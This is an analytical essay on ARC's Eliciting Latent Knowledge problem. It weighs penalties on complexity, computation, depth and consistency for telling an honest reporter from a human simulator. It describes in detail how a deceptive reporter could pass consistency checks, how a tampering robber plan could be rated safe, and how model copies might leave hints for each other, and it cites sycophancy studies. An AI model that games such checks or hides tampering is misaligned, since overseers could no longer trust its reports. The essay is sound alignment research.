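A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If those nodes meant something else, its answers would be gibberish. A human simulator reads only the nodes that represent the videos, so it would give sensible answers with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

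Christiano and colleagues proposed to exploit this by adding another penalty alongside the one on complexity or running time. It would equal the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works well, meaning roughly that people find its answers plausible given the predicted videos.

Penalizing the complexity of the predictor and reporter together has a natural justification. A penalty on the reporter alone fails when the translator needs too many parameters to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. But those definitions also carry a lot of information about the predictor, so the same parameters can help specify it. The predictor and translator together may therefore be little larger than the predictor alone.

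ARC gave a numerical example in the contest discussion. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only eight predictors give consistent answers when paired with a certain reporter. Someone who has the reporter needs only three more bits to identify the real predictor, which saves 997 bits.

Some invented sizes for the same example show how the penalty can favor the translator. The translator takes 2,400 bits and the simulator 2,000. The translator's total is 2,400 + 3, or 2,403 bits. If only 100 of the predictor's 1,000 bits concern how it represents videos, the simulator works with 2⁹⁰⁰ predictors, and its total is 2,000 + 900, or 2,900 bits. The translator has the lower total although it is the larger reporter. The comparison works only if a bit in the reporter counts as much as a bit saved in the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues say the two penalties must have equal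 weight.

Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm estimates how hard it is to find another one. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one that is still consistent with the reporter. The penalty is the complexity that this search removes, adjusted for any loss of consistency, plus the reporter's complexity. If the reporter is a translator, the search should remove little complexity.

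ARC itself points out two weaknesses in the algorithm. First, the simplest consistent predictor may be certain that nothing interesting will ever happen, so the consistency test has to cover conditional probabilities as well as individual answers. Second, a reporter could lower its penalty by making the search too hard to succeed. To prevent this, a real version would have to examine how much the reporter compresses each step of the predictor's training, not just the final result.

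#### A simulator with a memorised predictor

The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that has memorised the predictor. Before each answer, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with its memorised copy. If they match, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it gives nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it gets the best possible score for specificity, and the check takes hardly any computation.

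The memorised copy does take space. Let *T*, *S* and *P* be the lengths in bits of the translator, the simulator and the predictor. The memorising simulator takes about *S* + *P* bits, and the translator needs at least *T*. The breaker is sure to win if *T* is greater than *S* + *P*, that is, if the translator is longer than the simulator by more than the length of the predictor. With the invented sizes above, memorising brings the simulator to 3,000 bits, so it is penalised more than the 2,400-bit translator. If the predictor took only 100 bits, the simulator would need 2,100 and would be penalised less than the translator.

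Two contest entries tried to repair the method by also penalising any reporter that engineers could easily modify to work with many predictors. In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center replied with a scrambled version of the memorising simulator, in which removing the check would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. This reply again works only if the translator is much longer than the simulator, so that the scrambled version is still shorter than the translator.

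### Can a predictor be both huge and simple?

The counterexample needs a predictor with so many nodes that translation is long, and with so short a description that memorising it adds little complexity. A predictor can have both properties in a toy world. A rule of the same type as Conway's only has to state whether a cell will be alive at the next step for each combination of its present state and its number of live neighbours. There are two states and nine possible numbers, so the rule takes 18 bits. The 2021 post describes a board with 10¹⁰ cells along each side and a camera that records one frame every 10⁸ steps. A net with one node per cell per step would need 10²⁸ nodes for a single frame. So large a net can have a short description only because it reuses the same few parameters in different parts of the net.

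A good predictor of the real world needs both laws and a probability distribution over how the world starts out, and that distribution must give a high probability to arrangements of atoms that are people. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this distribution is necessarily complex, since it includes all the predictor's information about human psychology. This could undermine the counterexample, because a predictor with a detailed account of people may not be simpler than the human model.

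ARC answered that the predictor's description of people does not favor the translator, because both reporters fully specify how people answer questions and so save the same bits in that description. Suppose the laws take 100 bits and the description of people takes 2,000. Both reporters save the 2,000, which leaves only the other 100 to offset the translator's extra 400 bits. ARC did not think the presence of people would make the penalty work, but it said the question was not completely settled.

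This answer covers people but not the rest of the starting conditions. The vault's predictor must also account for walls, cameras and diamonds, which do not form from random atoms during a video. In the Game of Life, a particular pattern in a box of 2,570 cells would appear at a given place in a completely random start with probability 2⁻²⁵⁷⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁷⁴. Something must make such an object common if people meet it often enough to have a concept of it.

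The predictor's starting conditions might describe the object. The predictor is then no longer so simple, and the same definition of the object can serve both the translator and the predictor. The other possibility is that the predictor's rules produce the object from a simple start, much as people evolved. ARC mentions a predictor of this kind, although nobody could run one that simulated evolution atom by atom.

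An object produced by a simple process often has a short description too. If a pattern appears at a given place with probability *f*, a standard method from coding theory gives it a label of about log₂(1/*f*) bits, and anyone with the predictor's probabilities can recover the pattern from it. If *f* is one in a trillion, the label is about 40 bits long, whether the pattern has 3,000 cells or a million. A translator that could consult the predictor would need only the label to reconstruct the pattern.

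Christiano and colleagues suggest a related way to shorten the translator. They say it looks most promising when the predictor is very simple, because the reporter should then be compressible. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter need not specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. It could include only the facts that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and leave training to search for a definition that fits. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, while the human simulator has to store everything people believe about them. But the simulator fits those facts too, so the search would have to exclude it, and ARC did not know whether any simple restriction could do so.

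The short labels also have limits. To turn a 40-bit label into a pattern of a million cells, a reporter might have to rank an astronomical number of patterns by probability. The labels also work only if an object always has the same pattern, as it does in ARC's example. No two cats have the same arrangement of atoms, and a label for one arrangement does not identify which others count as cats. A breaker may still be able to combine a simple predictor with a long translator by limiting the reporter's computation or picking a concept as varied as "cat". ARC's example does not show that this combination is possible if only description length counts, because its objects are fixed patterns.

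A huge but simple predictor is also unlike the messy ones that worry ARC most. ARC offers two models for such a predictor: simple physical laws, which belong to a kind of mismatch that ARC considered unlikely, and simple rules of thought that apply very widely. A messy predictor would have a long description, so memorising it would take many bits. To be sure of defeating the penalty with a messy predictor, the breaker would have to claim that translation takes more bits than the human model and the entire predictor together. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter much less complex than its predictor as the "apparently typical" case, and they think the many-predictors penalty has significant promise in that case.

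## Penalties on computation and the cost of simulating a person

A human simulator may be slow to run even if its description is short. To answer even one question, it must compute what a person would conclude from the footage, while the direct translator only looks up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing or limiting the time a reporter takes to answer. The penalty in their pseudocode is the running time, which engineers would in practice calculate from the network's design. The penalty works only if training can change how long the reporter takes to answer a question.

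### Reusing the predictor's inference

Inference in a Bayes net is slow because it works backwards from an observation to its causes, and many combinations of causes might explain the same observation. Sampling forwards is easier, since it only requires drawing a value for each node at the top and then for the nodes that depend on it. A person who is unsure about *n* yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is four for theft and photograph but about a trillion for 40 facts.

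The predictor has to do inference in its own Bayes net to forecast the video. The speed penalty counts only the reporter's computation time, so the direct translator can use the results of that inference without being penalized for it. The human simulator needs conclusions from the human's Bayes net and has to infer them itself, which the penalty does count.

The breaker first replies by again proposing a very large predictor. In a net of 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question might require checking a great many nodes, which takes a long time even if the work at each one is trivial. In its contest post, the Alignment Research Center explicitly assumed, for the hard case, that each human concept depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's nodes. That is plausible if the predictor grows by modelling the same room in finer detail. If it grows by modelling other streets and cities, a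 smaller fraction of its nodes is relevant to the diamond, and the translator need not slow down.

Even where translation does slow down, the simulator's time may grow as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator reads 1 percent of the predictor's 10¹³ nodes at one step each, for a total of 10¹¹ steps. A simulator that checks every combination of unknown facts needs more steps than that once a question involves 37 such facts. Making the predictor ten times larger raises this threshold only to 40 facts. Real reasoners don't check every combination, but the example shows why the predictor's size alone does not determine which is faster. Reusing the predictor's work can reduce a reporter's length by no more than the length of the human model, which is fixed, but the time it saves can keep growing as the questions get harder.

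In ARC's Game of Life example, a penalty on computation works against the translator because of ARC's assumptions about how checking time grows with the size of an object. ARC assumes that the translator must compare every cell of an object's pattern with the grid, so its time grows in proportion to the number of cells. It also assumes that people see larger objects more coarsely, so the time needed to check their observations grows more slowly than the number of cells. But a translator can stop comparing at the first cell that doesn't match. If the cells were random, that would take two comparisons on average, however large the pattern, and only real objects and close imitations would need the full check. The human inference also has to go through every history of objects that might explain the counts, and ARC says little about how many such histories there are.

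### Are the training questions easy enough?

To defeat the speed penalty, the breaker must also assume that inference in the human net is easy enough on the training questions. If it is, the simulator's running time is bounded, and translation becomes slower than simulation when the predictor is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues concede that exact inference in the human net is implausible, because the world is full of problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. In their extreme example, a perfect simulator would have to decipher an encrypted message.

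One reply is that the simulator only has to match the translator on the training questions, and a hard case based on encryption might be too hard for both. If the predictor cannot read the message either, the translator has nothing to look up and so has no advantage over the simulator on that question.

The way people produce labels supports this reply. If a person, perhaps with AI assistants, reached a label by reasoning from the footage, then that inference fits within the budget and a simulator can repeat it. A question is really hard for the simulator only if the labeller knows the answer in some other way.

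Christiano and colleagues nevertheless wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the previous ones, because they could not rule out a clever dataset on which the translator would be faster by a large enough margin to win. The Alignment Research Center repeated this point in the contest post. It assumed that a person asking questions could not think of questions that required hard inference, but allowed that the designer of the training method might find a trick for generating them.

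The hope is reasonable because the builder chooses the training questions. The breaker chooses the predictor, including its size and concepts, so the builder can challenge a premise about the questions but not one about the predictor.

#### What the dataset would need

Encryption suggests that labels for hard questions could come from people who already know the answers. Someone who encrypts their own message knows what it says, although an identical person watching would need exponentially long to find out. The trusted operator ARC had already considered, who runs the vault and knows the plan, has the same advantage over an observer.

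The predictor must also represent the answer. Suppose an operator sets 40 hidden switches that together change the hum of the vault's machinery. The predictor has learned how each switch affects the sound and represents their settings. A person can only test guesses, and may have to try a trillion of them. If the training set asks whether switch 17 is on, the translator can read the answer from the predictor, while the simulator has to search for it.

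The simulator could still avoid translating by learning a quick rule that links the hum to the switches for this one kind of question, and imitating people everywhere else. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that translation be an efficient way to save time, and that no other change to the simulator save more. One puzzle would not be enough to ensure this. The builder would need hard questions so varied that learning a separate rule for each would incur a larger penalty than learning a general translator.

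A mixed reporter is a more serious worry. It could reason as a person would when that is quick and translate when it is not, which might be faster than doing either all the time. But successful tampering looks like an easy case to a person, because the diamond is on the screen and nothing seems wrong. The mixed reporter would therefore give the human answer, so hard questions elsewhere in the training set would not make it report the tampering.

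Christiano and colleagues accepted that honesty may not be exactly the best policy under the penalty. They would be satisfied if the best reporter at least contained a direct translator, since they regarded finding any question "to which direct translation is the answer" as the hardest part. If researchers knew which shortcuts such a reporter used, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on direct translation. They were most hopeful about combining penalties on computation with consistency checks.

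The breaker's replies to better training data also increase the computation the simulator needs, because it eventually has to imitate people helped by AIs that other AIs helped train. In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that this stronger simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might even answer every question correctly. It added that a builder would need a new argument to show this, and would have to ensure that the difficulty mattered for predicting the training labels.

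### Fast reporters that learn too little

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is more sceptical. A "speed prior" is a preference for programs or networks that compute their answers quickly. Hubinger calls ARC's case for it fragile, because it needs training questions on which nobody can always do the inference correctly. His main objection is that, if the penalty on time is strong enough, a lookup table that has memorised the training answers is faster than both the translator and the simulator, but useless on any new plan.

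To exclude the table, the builder must also penalise length, which makes the translator's length a problem again. The discussion of complexity used invented sizes of 2,400 bits for the translator and 2,000 for the simulator. If the penalty counts one bit as much as one millisecond, the translator must save more than 0.4 seconds per answer on average to incur the smaller penalty. If only one training question in 1,000 is hard, and the two take equally long on the rest, it must save more than 400 seconds on each hard one. A breaker who can make the translator arbitrarily longer can always raise this figure, unless the builder can make the questions harder to match.

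A preference for speed can also cause subtler errors than memorisation. Hubinger imagines a network that learns to predict spheres bouncing in a box. If nearly all collisions in training are between neighbours, the quickest network checks only neighbours for collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. The simplest network would instead apply one rule to every pair. Hubinger grants that more varied training data could correct this, and that it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

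The effect of a speed penalty depends on how speed is measured. A lookup table has many parts but can be shallow, with few steps in sequence, so penalising depth does little to exclude it. Penalising the total number of logic gates works better, because the number of gates is also a kind of description length. Hubinger found no strong reason to think this measure would or wouldn't strike the right balance for ELK. Hubinger expected a bias towards speed to make AI safer, though it might reduce performance, but did not expect it to solve the problem on its own.

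A review from the end of that year, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, agrees that the simulator could win unless the tuning is very careful. It adds that many arguments on both sides lack formal proofs, and that results about abstract machines and circuits may not carry over to neural networks.

### Reading the predictor early

Another penalty is based on the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the forecast video last. A reporter that depends on the video is suspicious, because the translator should need only the earlier results about the diamond from which the predictor derived the video.

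Christiano and colleagues proposed letting the reporter choose which parts of the predictor's internal state to read, and penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. This resembles attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a network and preferring the components that branch off early. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the raw inputs and redo the whole prediction itself. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives only the inputs and the random numbers that determine the predictor's state, and is penalized for recomputing anything else it needs.

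The translator thus can no longer use the predictor's inference without adding to its own computation, but it can stop sooner. Suppose the predictor simulates an hour of events in order, a thief takes the diamond in minute 10 behind a fake screen, and the screen rips in minute 50. The translator can answer "no, it is gone" after simulating ten minutes. The human simulator has to simulate the whole hour to find out whether people will see a clue. If every minute takes the same amount of computation, the human simulator needs six times as much as the translator.

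#### The careful robber

The breaker looks for a case in which the order is reversed, so that the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Continuing the simulation of a huge predictor is very expensive, so a reporter gains by checking at each stage whether it already has grounds for an answer. An honest reporter would stop only when it had grounds to say where the diamond will be. A faster one also stops when it has grounds to say what people will believe. With times added, ARC's example runs as follows:

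1. In minute 5, a skilled robber tampers with the camera so that it will go on showing the diamond whatever happens, and leaves no clue.
2. The predictor can now tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can't yet tell whether there will be a theft, because the robber will go ahead only if nobody can detect it.
3. The bad reporter stops here and answers that the diamond is still in the room.
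4. In minute 20, the robber takes the diamond. An honest reporter would have read this far and answered that it was gone.

The bad reporter can be even faster. People label only the questions they feel sure about, so it can answer "still there" as soon as it is very unlikely that anyone will be confident of a theft.

This story does not require an alien predictor. Burglars have a reason to deal with an alarm before stealing, and the vault's search will favour plans that start by disabling the camera if the reporter then answers that all is well. The careful robber is therefore a realistic danger once a reporter of this kind exists.

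It is less clear that training would produce such a shortcut. The shortcut has to save time on the training set, where the labels are correct, so it helps only when the predictor can determine early what people will believe and that belief is true. In most videos, people will think the diamond is safe because it is safe, so the predictor can't forecast the belief any faster than the fact. An exception might be a video where the camera freezes on a picture of a motionless room, nobody notices, and no thief comes, so the label "safe" is correct. The shortcut gives this answer as soon as the picture freezes, while the translator has to read on in case a thief comes.

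How common such cases must be depends on the size of the predictor. Let *q* be the fraction of training questions on which the shortcut works, *s* the computation it saves each time, and *c* the computation used to look for it on every question. The shortcut reduces total computation if *qs* is greater than *c*. If *s* is 1,000 times *c*, the shortcut must work on more than one question in 1,000. If a larger predictor makes *s* 1,000 times greater and *c* stays the same, the shortcut only has to work on more than one question in a million. The search might not need more computation as the predictor grows, because it can use a rough model of events instead of the predictor itself.

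But a training set of 10,000 questions has only about a 1 percent chance of containing a case that occurs once in a million. If it contains none, the shortcut adds *c* to the computation every time and saves nothing, so the penalty favours the translator. The careful robber example therefore requires a large predictor and at least a few suitable accidents in the training data. ARC's condition that the shortcut "ever helps on the training set" is easy to assume in a worst-case analysis but may not hold for a particular dataset.

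The builder could also add training examples on which the shortcut fails. An operator could disable the camera, steal the diamond and label the video truthfully, and a reporter that stopped early would get the answer wrong. The breaker would presumably answer, as before, that the reporter predicts the belief of the best-informed person, who would recognize any tampering an operator could carry out. The shortcut would then fail only on tampering that no person understands, which operators cannot demonstrate.

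ARC kept the reversed order as one of the features that contest entries had to handle. It also used the same structure in counterexamples to entries that penalised reading too many parts of the predictor.

### Speed and depth in trained models

There seems to be no published experiment that compares the honesty of reporters trained with and without a penalty on computation time or depth. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't show whether such a penalty works, since it leaves out methods that favour faster reporters. They also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, which sets aside the differences in computing effort that the penalty relies on.

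Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong, come closest to testing whether a model registers a user's belief before the truth. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models science questions that the models answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They then copied internal activity, one layer at a time, from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, to see whether the correct answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer in a form ready for output until layer 17. Disabling a small set of early components that carried the user's opinion removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy.

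So the user's belief reached the model's final position several layers before the answer did, which is the order the breaker needs. But the user had stated the belief, so the model did not have to predict it. Also, layer 17 is where the answer becomes ready for output, and the model may represent the relevant facts in some other form in earlier layers.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. They also examined which answer Llama-3.1-8B would have given if it had stopped at each layer. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed around layers 16 to 19. When the user gave one, no layer strongly favoured the correct answer, so a reporter that branched off earlier would not have recovered the truth by reading the model's preferred answer.

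The truth may also be hard to read from very early layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that probes for truth work well across a broad band of middle layers but are not well calibrated in the early ones. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) let models answer before their last layer to limit the harm from misleading prompts, but only from the second half of the network, because early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers. A strong penalty on depth could push a reporter to read from layers where the model has not yet computed the answer.

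One result points the other way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models report their own preferences accurately. A model with 14 billion parameters reported them markedly more accurately when researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained the later ones too. This suggests that a model reports information more faithfully if the information is stored early enough for later layers to use. But the experiment restricted where the model stored the information, not where a reporter read it, and it involved no observer whose mistakes a reporter could copy.

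ARC's argument for reading early also assumes that the predictor works through events in order, so that stopping sooner means having less information about what happens later. But the layers of a language model do not correspond to successive moments in a story. A network that processes the whole hour at once might represent the theft and the undisturbed picture in the same layer, and a penalty on depth would then not separate the two reporters.

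## Penalties on inconsistency and the intermediate model

The penalties on length and running time apply to a reporter one question at a time, and a human simulator can give a believable answer to a single question. Its errors may become visible only when someone compares many answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, in which tampering is obvious in one but not in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator. One such pair is weak evidence, because the tampering may have happened only in that case. But a reporter that never finds tampering unless people can see it for themselves deserves suspicion.

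A consistency penalty builds this suspicion into the training objective. Engineers run the predictor on many inputs, collect the reporter's answers and penalise patterns that people find implausible. They hope this will strengthen the speed penalty, because a simulator has to do extra work to keep its answers consistent across many inputs, while a translator's answers are consistent without extra work because they all describe the same world.

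The Alignment Research Center wrote in its contest post that a penalty based only on behaviour would most plausibly succeed by making the training objective computationally hard to game, for example with consistency checks.

### Witnesses who cannot confer

A police officer who suspects two witnesses of inventing a story can question them in separate rooms. Each can give a plausible account of the evening, but neither knows what the officer has asked the other. The easiest way for them to agree on every detail is to tell the truth.

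Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In this setting, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the verifier can learn from it only what could be checked with that much memory. Two provers that can't communicate have to prepare answers that agree whatever the verifier asks each of them, and in general even exponential time is not enough to do this for a false claim. The verifier can therefore trust them on a much larger class of problems, called MIP.

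Copies of a reporter that work on different inputs resemble these provers. Each copy sees its own input and doesn't know which other copies the engineers will compare it with. There are exponentially many possible combinations.

But in complexity theory, a proof shows that the verifier's questions are likely to expose any false story. ARC had no such proof for questions about diamonds, and its checks would depend on people's beliefs about the world, some of which are wrong.

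One commenter on the contest post worried that a very capable AI that realised engineers were comparing its copies could leave hints for the other copies somewhere in its environment. ARC called this an important family of counterexamples that its report had not really addressed. It didn't ask contestants to deal with it, and would have paid the top prize of $50,000 for a proposal with no other known flaw. It also suggested training each copy on the probability it gives to answers that agree with the others, instead of on its score in the game. Another idea was to run the copies under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. ARC thought this might defeat any adversary if the overhead were as low as 1,000 percent, but would not bet on it without a lot more thought.

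### From answers to a penalty

ARC's algorithm starts with a quantity that people can describe in words and a list of its possible values. Engineers run the predictor on many random inputs, ask the reporter for the value each time and count the answers. People then judge how implausible the resulting distribution is, which determines the penalty. For example, people believe that objects tend to stay where they are, so a reporter would get a large penalty if its answers had blocks jumping about from one moment to the next.

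Researchers later tried simpler consistency methods on language models, but ARC wanted checks that would also work on a predictor with alien concepts, and it did not know how to set these up in general. The checks have to allow for human mistakes without letting every reporter pass. Christiano and colleagues also thought there was a good chance that consistency should not be about probabilities at all. They worked out in more detail one family of checks that looks for strange correlations.

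### The tampering example

Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

Some of the vault's plans share a feature, *X*, that looks innocent. For example, they might repeatedly read the same location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and so help to take over the camera. The predictor has learned this, and given *X* it puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent. People can notice *X*, perhaps with a lot of work, but they don't know what it does, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent. Both put the chance that the vault really protects the diamond at 1 percent. So when *X* is present, the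 predictor gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe, while people give it 2 percent.

The translator reports the predictor's probabilities, 49 percent for tampering and 1 percent for a safe diamond. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, which ARC rounds to 0.5 percent.

The human simulator gets its figures in a different way:

1. It takes the forecast videos from the predictor. Half of them show a diamond.
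2. It works out what a person would conclude from each video. A person who sees a diamond has two explanations, tampering and a real defence, and thought them equally likely beforehand, so each now gets about 50 percent. Over all the videos, each gets 50% × 50%, or 25 percent.
3. It does the same for both events together. Beforehand, a person gives this 1% × 1%, or 0.01 percent. Seeing a diamond, which the person expected only 2 percent of the time, raises it to 0.01/2, or 0.5 percent. Only half the videos show a diamond, so the overall figure is 0.25 percent.

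Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent for the last figure, the person's belief after seeing a diamond, but their method for the 25 percent requires halving that 0.5 percent. The argument works with either number, because independence would give 25% × 25%, or about 6 percent.

| Given *X* | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before the video | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
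| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The simulator almost never reports both events because one is enough to explain the picture. Once a person decides that the camera feed is false, seeing a diamond in it is no longer a reason to think that the vault stopped the robber. This reasoning is sound for a single video, but over many videos it produces a strong negative correlation between two events that people believe to be unrelated.

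Engineers could detect this with few examples. If the reporter draws its answers according to these probabilities, 100 inputs with feature *X* would produce about six cases of both events under independence, but usually none with the simulator. Finding those inputs is harder. If only one random input in a million has feature *X*, the engineers need 100 million runs of the predictor or, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, a more efficient way of generating suitable cases.

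#### When the correlation appears

The correlation's size depends on how badly people misjudge what the camera will show. Suppose that when *X* is present, people give probability *h* to the diamond looking safe and the predictor gives it probability *a*, and let *k* = *a*/*h*. In this example, *k* is 25, and the simulator multiplies people's prior probabilities by *k*. The probabilities of tampering and safety each rise from 1 percent to *k* percent, and the probability of both together rises from 0.01 percent to 0.01*k* percent. If the two were independent, it would be 0.01*k*² percent, so the simulator reports both events only 1/*k* times as often as it should.

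If people overestimate how often the diamond will look safe, *k* is below 1 and the simulator reports both events too often. Engineers therefore need to know whether people overestimate or underestimate this frequency before choosing which correlation to penalise. They can find out by running the predictor on a random sample of inputs and comparing how often the diamond looks safe with how often people expected it to.

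If *k* equals 1, the simulator produces no inconsistency to penalise. Suppose people think a plan with feature *X* has a 49 percent chance of really defending the diamond and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the evidence, when the true chances are 1 percent and 49 percent. They expect the diamond to look safe about half the time, and it does. The simulator then reports what people expected, with no odd correlation, and is wrong about the diamond in nearly half of all cases. This is a serious gap, because an owner usually expects a vault to work. A check on some other feature or observation might close it, but the breaker can reply with a case where people predict that correctly too.

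The check can also penalise the translator. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the simulator will show the stronger negative correlation whenever the predictor expects the diamond to look safe more often than people do. A commenter objected that the simulator's figures depend only on people's beliefs and on how often the diamond looks safe, so they stay the same even if tampering and a real defence never occur together. If *X* made each of the two 25 percent likely, but never together, the translator would give 25 percent for each and zero for both together. It would incur a slightly larger penalty than the simulator, which would give 0.25 percent for both together.

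ARC agreed that such cases exist but expected them to be rare. Real correlations should differ from people's expectations about equally often in each direction, so the differences should roughly cancel out over many features, while the simulator's errors always go the way the engineers predict. ARC allowed for exceptions, such as a single strong correlation that outweighs the rest, or someone in the environment who wants the check to fail. The penalty therefore has to average over many features, and a reporter's result on any one feature is weak evidence.

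### How a bad reporter could pass

In ARC's counterexample, the bad reporter plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game" instead of only imitating human answers. This defeats the penalty only if a winning strategy exists and takes less computation than direct translation.

ARC suspected that a winning strategy always exists. If none did, the checks alone would determine the truth, which seems too much to expect. People who choose between two consistent stories usually rely on something more, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. ARC's guess is reasonable, and the case where *k* equals 1 supports it, because even an ordinary simulator passes the checks there.

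For the correlation check, Christiano and colleagues sketch a strategy of this kind:

1. Begin with the human simulator's beliefs about the current input.
2. Look for a feature *X* of the input, and two events, such that imitating a person would produce a suspicious correlation between the events.
3. Find out whether that correlation would be positive or negative.
4. Change the reported beliefs to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage.
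5. Repeat this for enough features to lower the total penalty.

In the tampering example, the diamond looks safe half the time. The cheating reporter could report both tampering and safety in 17 percent of those cases, and only one of the two, equally often, in the rest. Overall, it would then report tampering 29.3 percent of the time, safety 29.3 percent, and both together 8.6 percent, as independence requires. It would now pass the check while calling the diamond safe 29 percent of the time, although the diamond is actually safe only 1 percent of the time.

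The cheating reporter can even score better than an honest one. If it reports both events in 20 percent of the cases where the diamond looks safe, then overall it reports each event 30 percent of the time and both together 10 percent of the time, slightly more than the 9 percent expected if the events were independent. Engineers who penalise only negative correlations will rate this reporter as more consistent than an honest translator that describes a slightly negative correlation in the real world. Christiano and colleagues point out this problem. Ideally, the translator would receive the lowest penalty of all, but this is hard to arrange when people's own model of the world contains systematic errors. They had "very little idea" whether the problem was fatal.

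#### The expensive step

Every step of this strategy except the third depends only on the human model, so making the predictor larger doesn't slow those steps down. The third step must determine whether the correlation would be positive or negative, which depends on whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given *X*. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on several other inputs with that feature. These extra runs count as the cheat's own computation, so they could make it much slower than the translator, which needs only the predictor's existing run on the current input.

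ARC removed this difficulty by supposing that the bad reporter contains an intermediate model, better than the human model but far smaller than the predictor. Where people disagree with the intermediate model, they are probably wrong, and the bad reporter can use the disagreement to infer the direction of their error. In ARC's illustration, the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*.

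Suppose running a model once takes one step per node, and the translator has to read 1 percent of the predictor, or 10¹⁰*N* nodes. A hundred extra runs of the predictor would take 10¹⁴*N* steps, 10,000 times as many as translation. A hundred runs of the intermediate model would take 200*N* steps, and a million runs of it would take one five-thousandth as many steps as translation.

The intermediate model has to contain knowledge that people could not have acquired within the budget, because otherwise that knowledge would already be part of the human model. ARC therefore has to make the same assumption as in its case against AI-assisted science, this time about a model only twice the size of the human one.

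### The dispute over the intermediate model

One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest post accepted that the cheat was possible but doubted that the smaller intermediate model would make it worthwhile. The commenter argued that the predictor captures many things the intermediate model misses, so a cheat that relied on the intermediate model would fail the checks on those things.

The objector described two features that lead to tampering. One is "rowhammer", the memory trick from the tampering example, which the intermediate model represents. The other is a set of "eldritch hacks" that only the predictor represents. On inputs with rowhammer, the cheat and the translator both pass the check, and the cheat scores better because it is faster. On inputs with eldritch hacks, the cheat has no way to determine which correlation to fake, so it fails the check and the translator scores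 better. Engineers should therefore be able to set the weight of the consistency penalty high enough for the translator to score better overall.

ARC replied that the cheat would be only slightly less consistent than the translator and would gain more on speed or simplicity than it lost on consistency. Engineers could instead put consistency first and use speed only to break ties. But people are systematically wrong about some correlations, so the cheat might be more consistent than the translator.

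The objector accepted this last point but asked why the cheat should be only slightly worse. A model of size *N* is vastly different from one of size 10¹²*N*, so why would a model of size 2*N* repair a large majority of the discrepancies rather than a small fraction?

ARC gave three reasons. It did not expect the full predictor to predict much better than the model of size 2*N*. It thought even a vague idea of the gap between the predictor's probabilities and people's would be enough to correct most of a suspicious correlation. And it expected the most suspicious correlations to come from the largest gaps, which should also be the easiest for the intermediate model to find.

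The objector had also asked whether ARC would still have a counterexample if someone designed a check that always gave the translator the lowest expected penalty. ARC suspected it could extend its counterexample but conceded that this was not clear. It would have to show in more detail how the cheat defeats the check, and consistency across many inputs should be hard for a simulator that has no information about which inputs the engineers will compare. ARC said it would be excited to see such a check, or any concrete one that seemed workable.

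#### Does a slightly better model repair most errors?

ARC's second reason holds up well in the tampering example. If the diamond looks safe no more than about 55 percent of the time, reporting both events in 20 percent of the cases where it looks safe removes the negative correlation. This cheat requires knowing only that people's figure is too low, not what the predictor's figure is. Engineers could stop it by penalising positive correlations too, but they would then also penalise the translator whenever it reports a real correlation that people don't expect.

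The claim that the predictor is not much better than a model of size 2*N* is much weaker. It might be true, but ARC gave no argument for it. If, for illustration, each doubling of a model's size removes 5 percent of its remaining error, the roughly 40 doublings from the human model to the predictor remove 87 percent of the error. The first doubling removes only 5 percent, about 6 percent of the total improvement. On this assumption the objector is right, and the intermediate model removes only a small fraction of the error.

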